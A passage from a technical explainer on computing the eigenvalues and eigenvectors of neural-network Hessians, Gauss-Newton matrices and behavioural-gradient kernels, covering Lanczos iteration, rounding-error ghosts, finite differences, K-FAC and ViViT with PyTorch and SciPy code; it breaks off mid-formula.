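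Comparing the kernel and the Hessian numerically requires consistent scaling. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) divides $JJ^\top$ by the number of examples so that its eigenvalues are comparable with those of the Hessian of the mean loss. For cross-entropy, the kernel must also include the output curvature. *ViViT* (Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig, 2021) uses the matrix $B^\top JJ^\top B$, scaled for the mean loss. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $G$, and multiplying one of its eigenvectors by $J^\top B$ and rescaling gives the corresponding eigenvector of $G$.

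The plain eNTK and this weighted version can differ as much as $J^\top J$ and $G$ do. As the two-weight classifier grew more confident, the top eigenvalue of the eNTK rose from 4 to 20, while that of the weighted kernel fell from 0.786 to 0.133. The eigenvectors stayed the same in that case because both examples had the same output curvature. A real classifier is far more confident on some examples than on others, so the eNTK eigenvectors that Lin proposes as candidates for learned features need not correspond to the steepest directions of the cross-entropy loss.

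## How are the Hessian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors computed?

The 5,000-parameter network of Sagun and colleagues has a Hessian that takes only 100 megabytes in single precision (4 bytes per number), and a laptop can find all its eigenvalues. The time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so on ordinary hardware it is practical only up to tens of thousands of parameters. A classifier with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries that would take about 4 terabytes to store. Networks too large for full decomposition need algorithms that multiply the Hessian by vectors without ever storing the matrix. These algorithms return either a few eigenvectors from the ends of the spectrum or an approximate density of all the eigenvalues.

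### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

Choose a vector $v$ with one entry per parameter and take its inner product with the gradient of the loss. If $v$ stays fixed, the derivative of this number with respect to the parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\sum_j g_j v_j = \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\,v_j = (Hv)_i$$

The Hessian-vector product $Hv$ is the gradient of the single number $g^\top v$. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients for training, can compute it exactly, up to rounding, without forming $H$. Barak Pearlmutter published the method in 1994.

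For example, the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac52(ab-1)^2$ has gradient $g = 5(ab-1)(b,a)$, so $g^\top v = 5(ab-1)(bv_1+av_2)$. At $a=b=1$, the derivatives of $g^\top v$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both $5(v_1+v_2)$. All four entries of the Hessian are 5 at that point, so multiplying it by $v$ directly gives the same result.

As a rule of thumb, a Hessian-vector product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times the memory, according to a benchmark in the ICLR Blogposts. The benchmark timed products on a convolutional network and two transformers. They took two to three times as long as a gradient with JAX, a library that compiles the computation first, and four to five times as long on the transformers with PyTorch. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), one product for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, took about 5 seconds on 128 images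 on an Apple processor. The time grows in proportion to the number of images, so one product over 50,000 images would take more than half an hour on that machine.

The algorithms below also work for the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by $J$ and by $J^\top$, so computing $Gv = J^\top(S(Jv))$ takes three multiplications, each needing little compute.

### Power iteration

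The simplest algorithm starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by $H$ and rescales it to length 1. The software library *PyHessian* (2019) uses this method. If the starting vector is $\sum_i c_i v_i$ in terms of the eigenvectors, its components after $k$ multiplications are proportional to $c_i\lambda_i^k$, so the component with the largest $|\lambda_i|$ eventually dominates. If $v$ is the current vector, $v^\top Hv$ then gives the eigenvalue with its sign.

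Power iteration converges slowly when the leading eigenvalues are close. If they are 10 and 9, each multiplication shrinks the component along the second eigenvector by a factor of 0.9 relative to the leading one, so a hundredfold reduction takes 44 multiplications. If the two leading eigenvalues have the same size and opposite signs, power iteration does not converge. At $a=b=0$, the Hessian of the two-weight network has eigenvalues 5 and −5. From the starting vector $(1,0)$, the iteration alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and $v^\top Hv$ is zero at every step.

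Deflation finds the second eigenvector by removing the first from the matrix and repeating the computation. It replaces each product $Hv$ with $Hv - \lambda_1(v_1^\top v)v_1$, which sets the first eigenvalue to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each further eigenvector requires another run, and errors in the earlier ones carry over into the later ones.

### Lanczos iteration

Power iteration discards every vector except the latest. Lanczos iteration uses all of them. After $m$ multiplications it finds the best approximations to eigenvectors within the space spanned by $q_1, Hq_1, \dots, H^{m-1}q_1$, where $q_1$ is the starting vector. It does this by building a set of perpendicular unit vectors one at a time:

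1. Draw a random vector and rescale it to length 1. This is $q_1$. Set $\beta_0 = 0$.
2. Multiply the latest vector by the Hessian: $z = Hq_j$.
3. Record the curvature along it: $\alpha_j = q_j^\top z$.
4. Subtract the parts of $z$ that lie along the last two vectors: $z \leftarrow z - \alpha_j q_j - \beta_{j-1}q_{j-1}$.
5. Record the length of what remains: $\beta_j = \|z\|$.
6. Rescale the remainder to get the next vector, $q_{j+1} = z/\beta_j$, and return to line 2.

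Subtracting two components is enough because $H$ is symmetric, so the overlap $q_i^\top Hq_j$ with an earlier vector $q_i$ equals $(Hq_i)^\top q_j$. The vector $Hq_i$ is a combination of $q_1,\dots,q_{i+1}$, which are all perpendicular to $q_j$ if $i+1<j$, so the overlap is zero in that case.

The recorded numbers form a small matrix $T_m$, with the $\alpha_j$ on the diagonal and the $\beta_j$ directly above and below it. If $Q$ is the matrix with columns $q_1,\dots,q_m$, then $T_m = Q^\top HQ$. A standard eigensolver quickly finds the eigenvalues $\vartheta$ and eigenvectors $y$ of $T_m$. The values $\vartheta$, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of $H$, and the vectors $Qy$ approximate its eigenvectors.

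Take a Hessian with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0, and a starting vector with equal components along the three eigenvectors. Two steps give

$$T_2 = \begin{pmatrix}3.667&4.497\\4.497&6.729\end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues are 9.95 and 0.45. With the same two products, power iteration estimates the top eigenvalue as 9.91. The Ritz value 0.45 stands in for the pair 1 and 0, which two steps cannot separate. A third step recovers all three eigenvalues exactly.

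Ritz values converge to the extreme eigenvalues first. According to *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026), a moderate number of steps is therefore enough to compute those eigenvalues, even with $10^5$ to $10^8$ parameters. The method suits classifiers well because a few of their Hessian eigenvalues are typically much larger than the rest.

### A recipe in PyTorch and SciPy

SciPy's `eigsh` runs restarted Lanczos iteration. When it reaches its limit on stored vectors, it keeps the subspace containing the best approximations and continues from there. `eigsh` accepts a function in place of a matrix, so the user only has to write the Hessian-vector product. In the code below, `batches` is a fixed list of inputs and labels, and `N` is the total number of examples in it.

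```python
import numpy as np
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from scipy.sparse.linalg import LinearOperator, eigsh

model.eval()
params = [p for p in model.parameters() if p.requires_grad]
P = sum(p.numel() for p in params)

def flat(tensors):
    return torch.cat([t.reshape(-1) for t in tensors])

def hvp(v):
    v = torch.as_tensor(np.array(v).ravel()).to(params[0])
    total = torch.zeros_like(v)
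    for x, y in batches:
        loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="sum")
        g = flat(torch.autograd.grad(loss, params, create_graph=True))
        total += flat(torch.autograd.grad(g @ v, params))
    return (total / N).cpu().numpy()

H = LinearOperator((P, P), matvec=hvp, dtype=np.float32)
vals, vecs = eigsh(H, k=20, which="LA", tol=1e-3)

top = vecs[:, -1]
residual = np.linalg.norm(hvp(top) - vals[-1] * top) / abs(vals[-1])
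```

SciPy returns the eigenvalues in ascending order, so the last column of the eigenvector matrix is the direction of highest curvature. To compute 20 eigenvectors, SciPy stores 41 Lanczos vectors by default, which take nearly 4 gigabytes of RAM for ResNet-50. At 5 seconds per Hessian-vector product, the first 41 products take about three and a half minutes, before any restart.

The setting `which="LA"` returns the algebraically largest eigenvalues, while the default, `"LM"`, returns the largest in magnitude, including large negative ones. On the saddle with eigenvalues 5 and −5, the two would tie under `"LM"`. A LessWrong recipe, *recipe hessian eigenvector computation for pytorch models*, uses `"LM"`, while *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) uses `"LA"`. The difference can matter in practice, since Meterez and colleagues found large eigenvalues of both signs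 in language models. The setting `"BE"` returns half from each end of the spectrum. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, `"LA"` and `"LM"` agree because it has no negative eigenvalues.

The `"SM"` setting requests the eigenvalues of smallest magnitude, but it is not a practical way to list flat directions. According to SciPy's documentation, the underlying library is better at finding large values than small ones. The recommended workaround solves a linear system involving the Hessian at every step, which takes a lot of computation. A large network may also have hundreds of thousands of directions with almost no curvature, so any twenty of them would be an arbitrary selection.

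### The density of all the eigenvalues

The same small matrix $T_m$ also approximates the whole spectrum. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ has a weight equal to the squared component of the starting vector along its eigenvector, $(q_1^\top v_i)^2$. The weights add up to 1, and for a random starting vector each is $1/P$ on average. Lanczos iteration approximates this weighted distribution by $m$ points, which are the Ritz values. The weight of each Ritz value is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector $y$ of $T_m$. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0, each eigenvalue has a weight of one third, and two steps give a weight of 0.34 at 9.95 and 0.66 at 0.45. The approximation matches the moments of the true distribution up to order $2m-1$, which here are the averages of $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$ and $\lambda^3$. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature averages the approximations from several random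 starting vectors.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) tested the method in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* on a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the exact eigenvalue density. They replaced each Ritz value with a Gaussian of variance $10^{-5}$ and averaged ten runs of 90 steps. The area between the estimated and exact densities was about 0.0012, where the area under each is 1. They also applied the method to networks with tens of millions of parameters. For ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet training set, one run took about half as long as training the network.

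The number of random starts matters little for large networks because, with millions of eigenvalues, the random weights average out within a single run. Meterez and colleagues found that one random vector was sufficient and that the limiting factor was the number of steps.

A density estimated this way does not count exact zeros, so the fraction of eigenvalues reported as "zero" depends on a cutoff. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model with a billion parameters during training with weights rounded to a few bits, and treated every eigenvalue between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero. After 80,000 steps of 3-bit training, 41% of the spectrum fell in that range. The largest eigenvalue was about 6. A paper that reports such a fraction needs to state both the cutoff and the largest eigenvalue.

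### Choosing the data and the mode

The Hessian is an average over examples, so its eigenvectors depend on which examples are used. A small sample limits how many nonzero eigenvalues the Gauss-Newton matrix can have. With 128 images in ten classes, the maximum is $128 \times 9 = 1{,}152$ for any network. Every Hessian-vector product in a run must use the same sample, because Lanczos iteration assumes a fixed matrix.

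Results differ on how large a sample has to be. Meterez and colleagues compared 10 million with 100 million tokens and found no significant difference, even among very small eigenvalues. But Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, found more outliers as the sample of news text grew. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the large negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample of the model's own training data but persisted on text from outside that data. It is safest to repeat the computation with a sample several times larger and compare the results. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, also found that the training and test Hessians of the same image classifier differed clearly in magnitude.

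The line `model.eval()` in the recipe turns off behaviour used only in training. Without it, dropout would switch off random units on each pass, so every product would involve a slightly different matrix. Batch normalisation would rescale each unit's activity using the other examples in the batch, so an example's logits would depend on the rest of its batch. Ghorbani and colleagues dealt with this by defining the loss per batch instead of per example. The LessWrong recipe does not set evaluation mode, so users must do it themselves. There are reasons to stay in training mode, such as studying the exact objective that the optimiser minimised, but then every product must use the same batches and random numbers.

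### Rounding errors and duplicate eigenvalues

Lanczos vectors are perpendicular in exact arithmetic but gradually lose this property on a computer. *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic* (Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a 64 by 64 matrix in single precision. Within 30 steps, the errors in the computed $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ were many orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error of a single operation.

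Each Lanczos step is accurate on its own, but Christopher Paige proved that the vectors start to lose orthogonality when a Ritz value converges to an eigenvalue. New vectors should have no component along the eigenvector already found, but rounding leaves a tiny one. Multiplying by $H$ amplifies that component, as in power iteration, and after enough steps the algorithm finds the same eigenvector again, producing a duplicate, or "ghost", eigenvalue. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) shows several ghosts near the top eigenvalues of a single matrix.

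Ghosts are a particular problem for classifiers because researchers count isolated eigenvalues and compare the count with the number of classes. Granziol found multiple ghosts within 25 steps in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps when running the short recurrence above. The weights help to identify ghosts. A genuine single eigenvalue in that model should have a weight of around $1/P$, or $7\times10^{-10}$, whereas one spurious outlier in Granziol's comparisons had a weight of about $10^{-27}$.

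Duplicates distort the overall density much less. Anne Greenbaum proved in 1989 that a run with rounding errors gives the same numbers as an exact run on a larger matrix, whose eigenvalues lie in tiny intervals around the true ones. Duplicates then correspond to several eigenvalues in one interval, and their combined weight is close to the correct weight. Papyan found that the estimated densities were good on synthetic examples despite the duplicates. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) adds that duplicates use up steps that would otherwise help resolve the rest of the spectrum.

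Reorthogonalisation keeps the vectors orthogonal by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier vectors, not just the last two. This requires keeping all the vectors in memory. Papyan, who kept only three vectors at a time, pointed out that the 90-step runs of Ghorbani and colleagues stored the equivalent of 90 models. Papyan also put their running time at 90 times higher, but this looks like an overestimate, because reorthogonalising 90 vectors takes on the order of $90^2P$ operations, while 90 Hessian-vector products over 50,000 images take at least $90\times 50{,}000\,P$. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

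### Checking the result

A useful check comes from the recurrence itself. In exact arithmetic, the steps above satisfy $HQ = QT_m + \beta_m q_{m+1}e_m^\top$, where $e_m$ is the vector with 1 in its last place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by an eigenvector $y$ of $T_m$ gives

$$\|H(Qy) - \vartheta\,(Qy)\| = \beta_m\,|y_m|$$

The left side is the residual, which measures how far the approximate eigenvector is from satisfying the definition of an eigenvector. Some true eigenvalue always lies within this distance of $\vartheta$. The error in an eigenvalue estimate is usually much smaller than the residual. In the three-eigenvalue example, the estimate of 9.95 after two steps has a residual of 0.70 but an error of only 0.05.

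An eigenvector is harder to compute accurately than its eigenvalue, because the error in its direction is roughly the residual divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. With a residual of 0.1 and eigenvalues 10 and 9.9, the eigenvalue is accurate to 1% but the vector could be almost any mixture of the two eigenvectors. Interpreting a single direction therefore requires a far smaller residual than measuring the sharpness. Where several eigenvalues lie close together, it is better to report the space their eigenvectors span.

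Once the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality, $Qy$ may no longer have length 1, and $\beta_m|y_m|$ can be a poor estimate of the residual. The last line of the recipe therefore computes the residual directly, which takes one more Hessian-vector product. The product itself should also be tested by comparing $u^\top Hv$ with $v^\top Hu$ for two random vectors $u$ and $v$. The two should agree up to rounding. If they don't, the cause is usually dropout or a sample that changes between calls.

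### How far 1,200 steps can see

Meterez and colleagues ran the longest of these computations, taking 1,200 steps from each starting vector on their 150-million-parameter language model (168 million with its embedding tables). They computed every matrix-vector product over 10 million tokens. The plain recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps regardless of precision, so they stored all the vectors in single precision and ran the reorthogonalisation twice at each step. The basis for one saved model took about 750 GB, spread over 16 GPUs. Double precision didn't improve accuracy, but storing the vectors in 16-bit fp16 lowered it.

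Meterez and colleagues' rule of thumb is that $m$ steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the top eigenvalue. With 1,200 steps, this limit is about 1.4 million times smaller than $\lambda_1$, or about 0.00007 if $\lambda_1$ is 100. The error bands were wider for the Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix. They attribute this to the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, because the algorithm has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the values near zero. They estimate that this halves the effective number of steps, which makes the smallest resolvable eigenvalue four times larger.

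They also used Gauss-Radau quadrature to compute rigorous bounds on how many eigenvalues exceed a chosen value $\lambda$. This method adds one more point to the approximation, fixed at $\lambda$, and the weights above that point give the lower and upper limits. On synthetic matrices with known spectra, the estimates were close to the true values even far into the tail.

Computing 1,200 Hessian-vector products over 10 million tokens each means processing 12 billion tokens, four times as many as in the model's training run. If each product takes as much computation as two to four gradient evaluations, one starting vector takes as much as training the model 8 to 16 times.

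By the same rule, a 90-step run resolves eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/8{,}000$, and a 10-step run only down to about $\lambda_1/100$. Granziol's 10-step runs on a language model with 70 billion parameters had Ritz values as large as 82,000 in magnitude, so they could not resolve eigenvalues smaller than about 800 in magnitude. One run put the main peak of the density near 0.01 and another near $10^{-6}$. Both values are far below that limit, so they show only that the eigenvalues at the peak are small compared with the outliers.

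### Finite differences for the largest models

The largest models need many GPUs, each holding a slice of the parameters. The usual software for this, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), combines gradients across GPUs outside the record that automatic differentiation keeps, so a second differentiation is impossible. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid it by computing the gradient at two nearby points:

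$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Each Hessian-vector product takes two ordinary gradient passes. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one product took about 22 seconds on eight GPUs. The largest run used OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and ran for 10 steps without reorthogonalisation.

The step size $\varepsilon$ has to balance two errors. The approximation error grows like $\varepsilon^2$, because a longer step picks up changes in the curvature. The rounding error grows like $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}$ is the relative precision of the number format, because a short step subtracts two nearly equal gradients. The sum is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the cube root of $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}$. Granziol and Juarev work out the consequences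 for single precision and for bf16, a 16-bit format common in training:

| | fp32 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative precision | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Best step size, in theory | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | about 10⁻¹ |
| Typical error of a product | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |

These figures leave out the sizes of the gradient and higher derivatives, which vary between models, and the experiments did not match them exactly. On a model with 160 million parameters, isolated outliers appeared only for step sizes between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The method therefore includes trying several step sizes, because someone who tried only one from the theoretical range could have concluded that the model had no outliers.

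Granziol and Juarev also found that they could store the Lanczos vectors in bf16 with little effect on the spectrum, as long as the inner products stayed in fp32. Meterez and colleagues, who wanted to measure eigenvalues a million times smaller than the largest, reached the opposite conclusion about their 16-bit format.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

Finite differences and automatic differentiation compute slightly different quantities when the network has ReLU units. Automatic differentiation treats a ReLU's second derivative as zero everywhere, even at the kink, so it misses any curvature that the kinks add up to across many examples.

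Suppose the loss is the average over $N$ examples of $\max(\theta - t_n, 0)$, with thresholds $t_n$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. For large $N$ this is almost exactly $\theta^2/2$, a parabola with curvature 1. Automatic differentiation nevertheless gives a second derivative of 0 at every point, because each example's loss is linear except at its threshold. A finite difference with a step much longer than the threshold spacing $1/N$ gives 1, because the step crosses many thresholds and the slope changes at each one.

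Granziol and Juarev prove that, for smooth functions, a second difference of the loss is a weighted average of the curvature along the segment between the two end points. The step size therefore sets the scale at which curvature is measured. For a ReLU network, comparing the Hessian-vector product from automatic differentiation with finite differences at several step sizes shows how much curvature the kinks contribute. If they disagree, the eigenvalues from automatic differentiation are right only for movements too small to switch units on or off.

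### K-FAC and the block-diagonal assumption

An alternative is to approximate the matrix with one simple enough to decompose exactly. The best-known method of this kind is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015. It simplifies the Fisher form of the Gauss-Newton matrix in two stages.

The first stage keeps only the curvature within each layer and sets the entries that link different layers to zero. This leaves one square block per layer. The second stage simplifies each block. For a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient of a log-probability with respect to $W$ is the outer product $ga^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average of $aa^\top \otimes gg^\top$ over the examples and over labels drawn from the model.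 The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC replaces the average of the products by the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have $10^{12}$ entries, while the two factors have a million each and together fit in 8 megabytes. If $u$ is an eigenvector of the first factor with eigenvalue $\mu$, and $w$ is an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue $\nu$, then the weight change $wu^\top$ is an eigenvector of the block with eigenvalue $\mu\nu$. Decomposing the two small factors therefore gives all million eigenvectors, including the flat ones that Lanczos iteration cannot reach, which is why K-FAC is also used in work on editing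 weights.

The replacement is exact when $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ are uncorrelated across examples, but it can fail badly when they are correlated. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with $a^2=1$ and $g^2=0$ on half the examples and $a^2=0$ and $g^2=1$ on the other half. The true curvature is zero, but K-FAC estimates it as 0.25.

Granziol and Juarev tested the first stage, the assumption that layers do not interact, on the Hessians of two language models. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector $v$ and took one layer's part of $Hv$. Then they set $v$ to zero outside that layer, multiplied again, and compared the same layer's part of the two products. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two parts would be identical.

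| | Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters, general text | DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion, fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|
| Layers compared | 28 | 24 |
| Relative error | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.31 | 0.004 |

An approximation that predicted zero for every product would have a relative error of 1, so the block-diagonal version did hardly better than predicting zero on the first model and worse on the second. The first model's error is consistent with its cosine of 0.31. With a random $v$, the contributions from other layers are unrelated to the layer's own, so this cosine means that the layer's own curvature accounts for about a tenth of the squared length of the product. The expected error is then about 0.95, close to the measured one.

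The second result is harder to accept. An error of 1.21 with a cosine near zero implies that the layer's own product was nearly perpendicular to the full product and about 0.7 times as long. The full product contains the layer's own product plus unrelated contributions, so the two should point partly the same way. Noise in the finite differences is a more likely cause of the mismatch than coupling between layers, particularly because the products were tiny and Granziol and Juarev left this model in training mode.

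Even the first result bears only indirectly on K-FAC. It concerns the Hessian, which includes the residual term, while K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. Repeating the experiment with $Gv$ in place of $Hv$ would test K-FAC's assumption.

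## How is the singular value decomposition of the behavioural gradients computed?

In most studies the behavioural-gradient matrix $J$ is much wider than it is tall, because a few thousand examples give far fewer rows than the network has parameters. For a small network, $J$ can be decomposed directly. For a larger one, the decomposition can be computed from the much smaller matrix of inner products between the rows of $J$. For the largest networks, Lanczos iteration finds the leading singular vectors without storing either matrix.

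| | 1,000 images, 10 classes, 1 million parameters | 1,000 inputs, 100 classes, 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of $J$ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Memory for $J$ | 40 GB | 40,000 GB |
| Memory for $JJ^\top$ | 0.4 GB | 40 GB |
| Memory for one Lanczos vector | 40 kB | 400 kB |

All sizes are for single precision, and the 40,000 GB is Lin's estimate.

### Decomposing J directly

One backward pass from one logit on one example gives one row of $J$, so the smaller case above takes 10,000 backward passes, which can run in batches. A standard SVD routine then needs on the order of $(NC)^2P = 10^{14}$ operations. With 50,000 parameters and still 10,000 rows, $J$ would take only 2 GB, and the direct method would be the simplest choice.

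Randomised algorithms find only the $k$ leading singular vectors, in time proportional to $k\,NC\,P$. They normally still require the whole matrix in memory (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, *Sven*, 2026).

### The Gram matrix

The matrix $JJ^\top$, the eNTK, is also called the Gram matrix of the rows. Its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of $J$, so the SVD takes four steps:

1. Compute the rows of $J$ and their inner products, which form $JJ^\top$.
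2. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors $u_k$ of this matrix.
3. Set $s_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}$.
4. Recover each right singular vector as $v_k = J^\top u_k/s_k$.

The last step doesn't require forming $J$. With $u$ held fixed, $J^\top u$ is the gradient of the single number $\sum_{n,c}u_{nc}f_c(x_n,\theta)$, so one backward pass over the examples computes it. In the two-weight network, $u=(1,2)/\sqrt5$ gives $J^\top u = \sqrt5\,(1,1)$, and dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ gives $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, as before.

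The inner products take most of the time. There are $10^8$ pairs of rows in the smaller case, and each pair takes a million multiplications. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) describes two ways to reduce the time. One uses automatic differentiation to multiply the kernel by each column of the identity matrix. This saves a factor of roughly $C$ for a fully connected network, but it can be slower for a convolutional one, whose forward pass uses each weight many times. PyTorch's *Neural Tangent Kernels* tutorial gives code for this method and for computing the inner products directly.

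The other method uses the fact, also used in K-FAC, that the gradient for a weight matrix is an outer product $ga^\top$. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore $(g\cdot g')(a\cdot a')$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing it this way takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. If a network reuses a weight matrix at many positions, the gradient is a sum of outer products and the saving is smaller.

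The program can also build the Gram matrix one layer at a time, because the matrix is the sum of the layers' Gram matrices. It can discard each layer's part of $J$ after adding that layer's Gram matrix to the sum, so it never needs to hold the full 40 GB in memory.

The Gram matrix still grows with the square of the number of rows. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that the full matrix for an ImageNet classifier, in double precision, would need more memory than most datacentres have. With 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, it would take about 13 million terabytes. The usual solution is to use only some of the outputs. *Spectral Reach* (2026) decomposed the kernel of a language model with 3.8 million parameters, using 256 positions from one text and 40 vocabulary entries. This gives 10,240 rows, almost the same as in the smaller case above.

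Squaring also loses precision, which matters when counting near-zero singular values. Bright-Thonney and colleagues point out that a Gram matrix in single precision resolves singular values only down to about $3\times10^{-4}$ times the largest. A singular value $10^{-4}$ times the largest becomes an eigenvalue $10^{-8}$ times the largest, which is below the rounding error. Converting the rows to double precision before multiplying them lowers the limit to about $10^{-7}$, the accuracy of the rows themselves.

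### Lanczos iteration on J(Jᵀu)

Lanczos iteration needs only the product of $JJ^\top$ with a vector $u$. A backward pass computes the vector-Jacobian product $w = J^\top u$, summed over all the examples. A forward-mode pass then computes the Jacobian-vector product $Jw$, which is the change in every logit when the parameters move along $w$. Lin uses $2k$ Lanczos steps to approximate the top $k$ singular vectors.

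In the code below, `inputs` is a fixed list of batches and `C` is the number of classes.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from scipy.sparse.linalg import LinearOperator, eigsh
from torch.func import functional_call, jvp, vjp

model.eval()
theta = {k: p.detach() for k, p in model.named_parameters()}
ref = next(iter(theta.values()))
sizes = [len(x) for x in inputs]

def Jt(u):
    u = torch.as_tensor(np.array(u)).to(ref).reshape(-1, C)
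    total = {k: torch.zeros_like(p) for k, p in theta.items()}
    for x, part in zip(inputs, u.split(sizes)):
        _, pullback = vjp(lambda th: functional_call(model, th, (x,)), theta)
        for k, grad in pullback(part)[0].items():
            total[k] += grad
    return total

def J(w):
    return torch.cat([jvp(lambda th: functional_call(model, th, (x,)),
                          (theta,), (w,))[1] for x in inputs])

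def gram(u):
    return J(Jt(u)).reshape(-1).cpu().numpy()

n = sum(sizes) * C
K = LinearOperator((n, n), matvec=gram, dtype=np.float32)
lam, U = eigsh(K, k=20, which="LA", tol=1e-3)
s = np.sqrt(lam)
v_top = {k: g / s[-1] for k, g in Jt(U[:, -1]).items()}
```

Forty steps on 1,000 images take 40,000 products of each kind. For a fully connected network with a million parameters, that is a few hundred billion operations, compared with $10^{14}$ for the plain Gram matrix. Computing the Gram matrix with the outer-product trick removes most of this advantage and gives every singular value instead of the top 20. Lanczos iteration is the better choice when $NC$ is too large for a full decomposition, or when the architecture has layers that the trick does not cover. The *Position* (2025) paper on linear operators presents *curvlinops*, a library of curvature matrices in this matrix-free form.

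### ViViT and the Gauss-Newton eigenvectors

*ViViT* uses the same method to compute the eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, replacing $J$ with $B^\top J$, where $BB^\top$ is the output curvature. For each example and class $c$, Dangel and colleagues backpropagate the vector $\sqrt{p_c}\,(e_c - p)$, where $e_c$ is 1 for class $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The resulting $NC$ vectors, divided by $\sqrt N$ for the mean loss, are the columns of a matrix $V$ with $G = VV^\top$. Decomposing the small matrix $V^\top V$ gives the eigenvectors of $G$, with no approximation beyond the choice of examples.

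Dangel and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network with 895,210 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, using a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. The largest batch that fitted was 909 images for the eigenvalues and 677 for the top eigenvalue with its eigenvector. The eigenvector needs more memory because their method keeps $V$ until the end. Stored in full, $V$ would take 24 GB for 677 images, but it fitted because the software stores the gradients of fully connected layers as outer products. On 128 images, the method was faster than power iteration for computing more than one eigenvector, and each additional eigenvector took little extra time.

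The exact version is impractical when there are many classes. When Dangel and colleagues used the decomposition to compute an optimisation step for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, only 13 images fitted in GPU memory. To save memory, they draw one random vector per example from a distribution whose average outer product is the output curvature. For softmax, this vector can be the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. $V$ then has $N$ columns instead of $NC$, which let them fit 640 images.

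To compare the leading eigenvectors of two matrices, Dangel and colleagues use the overlap of the spaces they span. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are $k$ orthonormal eigenvectors of each matrix, the overlap is

$$\frac1k\,\|A^\top B\|_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical spaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random ten-dimensional spaces in that CIFAR-10 network would have an overlap of about 0.00001. On the full training set, the top ten eigenvectors of $G$ and of the Hessian had an overlap of at least 0.85 for all but a short phase at the start of training. The agreement was slightly weaker on CIFAR-100. In this network the residual term therefore had little effect on the steepest directions, and an SVD of $B^\top J$ found nearly the same space as Lanczos iteration on the Hessian.

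### Large vocabularies

Language models have far too many classes for this approach. Lin studied Gemma-3-270M, whose vocabulary has 262,144 entries, on 1,024 short texts. With one prediction per text, $J$ has 268 million rows, and a single Lanczos vector takes about 1 GB.

Lin's shortcut relies on the last layer, which computes the logits as $f = Wr$ from a hidden vector $r$ with only 640 entries. If $J_r$ contains the gradients of $r$, then $J = (I\otimes W)J_r$ for all parameters outside $W$. The small matrix

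$$\tilde K = (I\otimes M)^{1/2}\,J_rJ_r^\top\,(I\otimes M)^{1/2}, \qquad M = W^\top W$$

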